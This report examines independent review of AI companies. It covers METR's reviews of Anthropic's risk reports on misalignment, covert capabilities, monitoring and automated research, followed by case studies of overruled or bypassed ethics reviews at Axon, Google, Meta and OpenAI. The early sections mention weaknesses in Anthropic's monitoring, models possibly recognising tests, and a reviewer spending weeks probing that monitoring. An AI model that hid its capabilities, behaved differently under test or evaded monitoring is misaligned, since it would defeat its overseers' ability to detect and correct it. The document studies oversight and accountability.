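METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has gone further and checked a company's own reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. One part concerns *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low and set out its argument as eight claims.

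Anthropic's report begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

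Laying out the argument like this lets a critic accept one step and reject another, as METR did in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

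The reason for a verdict matters as much as the verdict, because one based on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance that a model is capable of catastrophic covert harm, a 20 percent chance that a capable model would attempt it, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2 percent. If the first figure rises to 60 percent for a more capable later model, the risk becomes 6 percent, even though the safeguards and the training are as good as before.

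Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, which an outsider could not have learned from the public version. But the reviewers had only the internal report to work from, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had run its tests properly.

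Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes after comments from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

A second review from METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), found a similar pattern in the section on the risk that AI speeds up AI research too much for people to keep control. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

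*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic said publicly that its research had accelerated, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that the factor could plausibly be above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement may have been true, but "about two" would have been more informative.

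In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict, that the risk from an earlier model was very low, but called several supporting claims weak. Repeated agreement could mean that Anthropic judges risk well or that METR is too lenient. Only a case in which the risk turned out to be high would show which.

### What auditors may see and publish

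METR's access has grown quickly. It received unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Between August and October 2026, it also saw internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, and could question researchers about them. It did not request or receive access to try those models itself.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

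Giving reviewers deeper access can make their published results harder to check. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, which drew on one document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a much more thorough study of how far AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only describe the missing evidence and state where its conclusions depended on it.

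Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions in that study matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That is a reasonable ground for hiding a training method, but the company decides for itself when it applies, and readers cannot tell whether it redacted too much.

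### Independence and who pays

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. METR's critics want more than that. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has close ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

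METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

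The new terms, which Anthropic published a month after Gyges wrote, address the veto but not the other objections. Six people cannot follow everything a large AI company does, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The October review is some evidence against the charge of leniency, because METR called the report far from adequate when Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing. METR also found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, after a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get around it.

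METR depends less on the companies it evaluates for money than most auditors do. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Certification bodies, such as the firm that audited AstraZeneca, charge the companies they examine.

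Anthropic is also using the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, so Accenture has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe. This fits poorly with Anthropic's condition that evaluators should not depend on it financially.

The best evidence on whether pay affects what auditors report comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several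 things at once, so it does not show how much the fee alone contributed.

A regulator could copy the Gujarat approach for hiring software by assigning auditors to companies and having a second team recalculate some of the ratios from the same applications. This would be much harder for Anthropic's risk report because nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model is misaligned, whereas the second team in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney.

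## Cases where a review was overruled, bypassed or gave the wrong answer

Auditors whose pay does not depend on the company may report more honestly, but the company can still ignore their report or decide before it arrives. In six well-documented cases from 2019 to 2026, people blamed a failed or weakened review on one of four things: the reviewers had no authority, they came in too late, their criteria permitted the harm, or the company cut the process to move faster.

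### Axon's Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its AI ethics board, a group of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy, advised it on planned products. The board could not veto anything, but its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that its operating principles required Axon to consult it before announcing an armed drone.

In spring 2022, Axon's AI ethics board considered a small trial of a Taser-carrying drone that police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Members voted 8–4 against the trial but, because Axon was free to go ahead, also set out the controls a trial would need. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. The board learned of the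 plan only days before the announcement and begged Smith to hold back. Nine members resigned on 6 June.

The evidence is unusually good because both sides spoke on the record. The nine members who resigned gave their reasons in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), and the Associated Press interviewed Smith and several members for Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith said he had wanted to start a public conversation, Axon had not launched any product, and people could now see that "our board is not a whitewash". Axon had published the board's objections itself.

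Axon paused the drone project on the day of the resignations, though it later bought a maker of military drones. The nine also listed advice that Axon had followed, such as keeping facial recognition out of its products and withdrawing a tool that collected data from social media. The decision on facial recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, the Daily Herald reported that Axon had begun testing the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada. Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch.

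### Google's external council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was supposed to consider the hardest questions that arose under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced its eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, on 26 March 2019. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions.

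Time reported that within a week one person had declined the invitation to join Google's council and that Google's staff had petitioned against another, Kay Coles James. She was president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and her statements about transgender people had angered them. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting. In a note on its original post, Google said that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

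Google later commissioned outside assessments of individual products, but its own executives still decide on launches. The council might not have changed much if it had survived, because it would have met four times a year and could have discussed only a few of Google's hundreds of reviews.

### Google's review of a paper on language models

Google also reviews its employees' research papers before publication. In late 2020 it ordered Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to retract a paper she had co-written. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that large language models use a great deal of energy, learn from racist and sexist text in datasets too large to check, and can produce convincing misinformation. Such models were already important to Google's search engine.

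Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email by Gebru and one by Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. They disagree on most of what matters:

| Point | Gebru's account | Dean's account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She told the public relations and policy staff before writing the paper, and waited two months for their feedback | The reviewers received the paper a day before the deadline instead of two weeks |
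| Reasons | Her manager could read her a confidential document, but she could not know who had written it | The authors learned that they had ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias |
| Departure | Google fired her | She resigned by setting conditions that Google would not meet |

Both accounts of the notice could be true, because telling colleagues about a planned paper is different from submitting it for review. Dean's criticism of the content is easier to check. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in a draft, including some to work on smaller models and on measuring bias. The authors thought this work had not gone far enough. Even if they had missed important studies, the usual remedy is to add them. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for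 sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

Later that month, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. The sensitive topics included bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). VOA Learning English notes that Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review, so the review cannot be assumed to explain the retraction order.

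More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021, Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). That month, Google's research executives promised that before July they would change how the company reviews papers, and teams were already testing a questionnaire about risks (BusinessLIVE, 2021, *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*). The paper itself came out in March.

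This was a review of research, not of an AI system. It matters for product reviews because product reviewers rely partly on the company's own researchers to learn what can go wrong with a product.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. In August 2025 Reuters reported that these rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules also allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family if it added that the claim was untrue.

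According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the examples about children after Reuters asked about them, and spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Stone also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters pointed out, and it declined to share the new version. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes the rules for teenagers' use of chatbots that Meta added after the criticism.

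The examples about children may have been a mistake that busy reviewers overlooked in a very long document. If so, approval by three departments and an ethicist gave little assurance about the passages that most needed review.

Court documents from January 2026 concern another decision about minors: whether they should have access to Meta's AI companions at all. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that, according to internal documents in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved access although safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that Zuckerberg rejected those controls, though he also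 opposed explicit conversations with minors. In IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*, Stone, speaking for Meta, calls the state's account inaccurate and based on selective information. That objection deserves some weight because the attorney general chose which messages to file, but the messages are better evidence of what staff advised than anything Meta has published.

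### Meta's automated risk reviews

Before Meta changes Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, it checks whether the change could violate privacy, harm minors or spread false or toxic content. These reviews cover all kinds of product, not only AI. Until 2025, people did almost all of them, and a product team could not launch a change without the reviewers' approval.

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of the assessments. A team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. People would review a project only in some cases, such as when it involved new risks or the team asked for their opinion.

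Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would audit them, while people still handled novel and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought reviews needed more AI to be both fast and good, provided people kept a check on it.

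Meta went ahead with automating its risk reviews. In autumn 2025 it reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in privacy and risk management, and Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes Meta telling staff that automation meant "we don't need as many roles". The following spring, Meta's chief compliance officer for products described the new system in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). He wrote that Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year, that AI usually does a first pass while experts check for accuracy, and that manual work should be "the fallback — not the default".

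Protti does not say how many of the AI's decisions the experts check, or how often they find a mistake. If Meta automated 18,000 reviews a year and its experts rechecked 300 of them at random without finding an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 180 reviews a year. The old reviewers also made mistakes, but nobody has published their error rate, so the new process could be better. Microsoft also lets software assign requirements based on a questionnaire, but its sensitive cases still go to an additional review.

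### OpenAI's launch reports

OpenAI publishes safety reports with its major launches to explain how it tested a product and what risks remain. David Robinson led the writing of these reports for 12 launches and resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), his main charge is that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

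Robinson also objected to OpenAI's policy of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures become larger as systems become more capable. Robinson wants standards closer to those for nuclear power. In the same report, OpenAI says it continues to improve its safety measures. However, Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had delayed a model's release over safety concerns.

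Someone who worked on 12 launches is well placed to judge a company's culture, but a criticism of a whole culture is harder to check than an 8–4 vote. Other departures and the closure of safety teams are consistent with the criticism. The Next Web lists three safety teams that OpenAI dissolved between May 2024 and February 2026. One was the Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. Its co-leader Jan Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August 2026 the heads of ethics and of safety systems had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). But people leave companies for many reasons, and a company can dissolve a team and give its work to others.

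Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics staff, resigned in March over how the company proceeded with a Pentagon partnership (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). The dispute was about a contract, and it is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety reviews because Kalinowski worked on hardware.

### Testing the four explanations

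Each case seems to belong under one of the four explanations, but only one of them fits its label really well.

| Case | Obvious explanation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Axon's drone | No authority | Partial: Axon had often followed the board's advice |
| Google's council | No authority | Poor: the council never gave any advice |
| Google's review of the paper | Too late | Partial: the reviewers were late but had plenty of power |
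| Meta's chatbot rules | Criteria permitted the harm | Good for the rules, poor for the decision on minors' access |
| Meta's automated reviews | Cut for speed | Partial: speed was one aim, but the effect on quality is unknown |
| OpenAI's launches | Cut for speed | Partial: Robinson also objects to the policy of fixing problems after release |

If Axon's board had held a veto over products, Smith could still have announced the school drones without asking it, because there was no product yet to veto. The members had accepted from the start that they were only advisers, and they resigned because Axon had stopped consulting them. Their resignations had more influence than their vote, because Axon did not drop the drone after the vote but paused it after they resigned.

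The more likely problem, which the four explanations leave out, is that Google's reviewers were judging criticism of a technology their employer was selling. An earlier deadline would not have changed that, and the reviewers could have had the paper two weeks earlier and still ordered its retraction. They also had enough authority. A written list of the grounds on which Google may block a paper would at least have shown whether this paper met any of them.

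More time would not have helped with Meta's chatbot rules either, because a careful tester who saw a chatbot flirt with a child could have looked up the rules and passed it. The rules themselves had to change, and Meta changed them within weeks of the questions from Reuters. If the court documents give a fair picture, staff had already recognised the danger of the companions and would have learned nothing new from better criteria. They needed someone with the power to say no to the chief executive, and few companies have such a person.

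A slower schedule at OpenAI would address only half of Robinson's complaint. A company that plans to find some of its problems after release has already decided that some failures are acceptable. Reviewers given another month would still apply that criterion, even if nobody had written it down.

Meta's automation of reviews is the hardest case to classify because no one has yet traced a harmful launch to it. It is included because the automated process might let harmful products through, though the audit results could show that this concern is unfounded.

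### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

We can't estimate from these six cases how often reviews are overruled, bypassed or wrong, because the press does not pick its cases at random. If a reviewer persuades a team to drop a dangerous feature, the feature harms nobody and the story usually doesn't leak. The public learned about some of Axon's good decisions in detail only because nine people listed them in a resignation letter.

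The bias also makes companies with reviews look worse than companies without them. For example, two firms might each plan 50 dangerous products. Reviewers at the first firm stop 45 and miss five, and journalists write about the five failed reviews. The second firm has no reviewers and launches all 50. Its products may cause scandals, but none will count as a failed review. Similarly, a company can be embarrassed by its ethics board resigning only if it appointed one.

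Some failures are also easier to discover than others. When a manager overrules reviewers, they are angry and may talk to a reporter. Reviewers who approve something harmful may not notice the harm, and if they do, they have good reason to keep quiet. The Meta rules became known only because the document reached Reuters. The true share of cases where the criteria permitted the harm is therefore probably higher than one in six.

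### Ethics washing, or a standard to hold companies to

Critics who dismiss companies' boards, principles and reviews as ethics washing can cite these cases. Google dropped its council of eight distinguished members nine days after announcing it, and a chief ethicist approved Meta's rules with the passages about children still in them. In an email partly about Google's diversity programmes, Gebru told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", which applies to ethics documents too. She recommended holding leaders accountable and seeking outside pressure instead.

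The opposing argument is that a public commitment gives staff and critics something definite to hold a company to. This worked at Axon, where the whole board signed a statement of concern about the school drones, including the four members who had not joined the majority against the small trial. Members who disagreed about armed drones could still agree that Axon should have consulted them properly. When Google deleted its 2018 weapons pledge in 2025, staff and critics could quote the original text. Meta kept its detailed chatbot rules secret, so outsiders could not quote them until they leaked.

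The charge of ethics washing goes too far as a general description of company ethics. Axon gave up facial recognition for about six years on its board's advice, although its police customers might well have bought the technology. A company that only wanted to look good would have chosen a less expensive way to do it. But Axon could return to the technology when it chose, just as Google could rewrite its pledge. Employees who use the standard can also put their jobs at risk. Gebru lost hers in a dispute over a review, whereas Axon's board members had other careers to go back to.

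Public principles therefore seem more useful for exposing broken promises than for preventing them. Legal duties constrain companies more, even in these cases. A court process required Meta to give its internal messages to New Mexico's attorney general. Meta also has to review its products for privacy under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission that dates from 2012. When it automated its reviews, Meta announced internally that its European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and data for users in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms.
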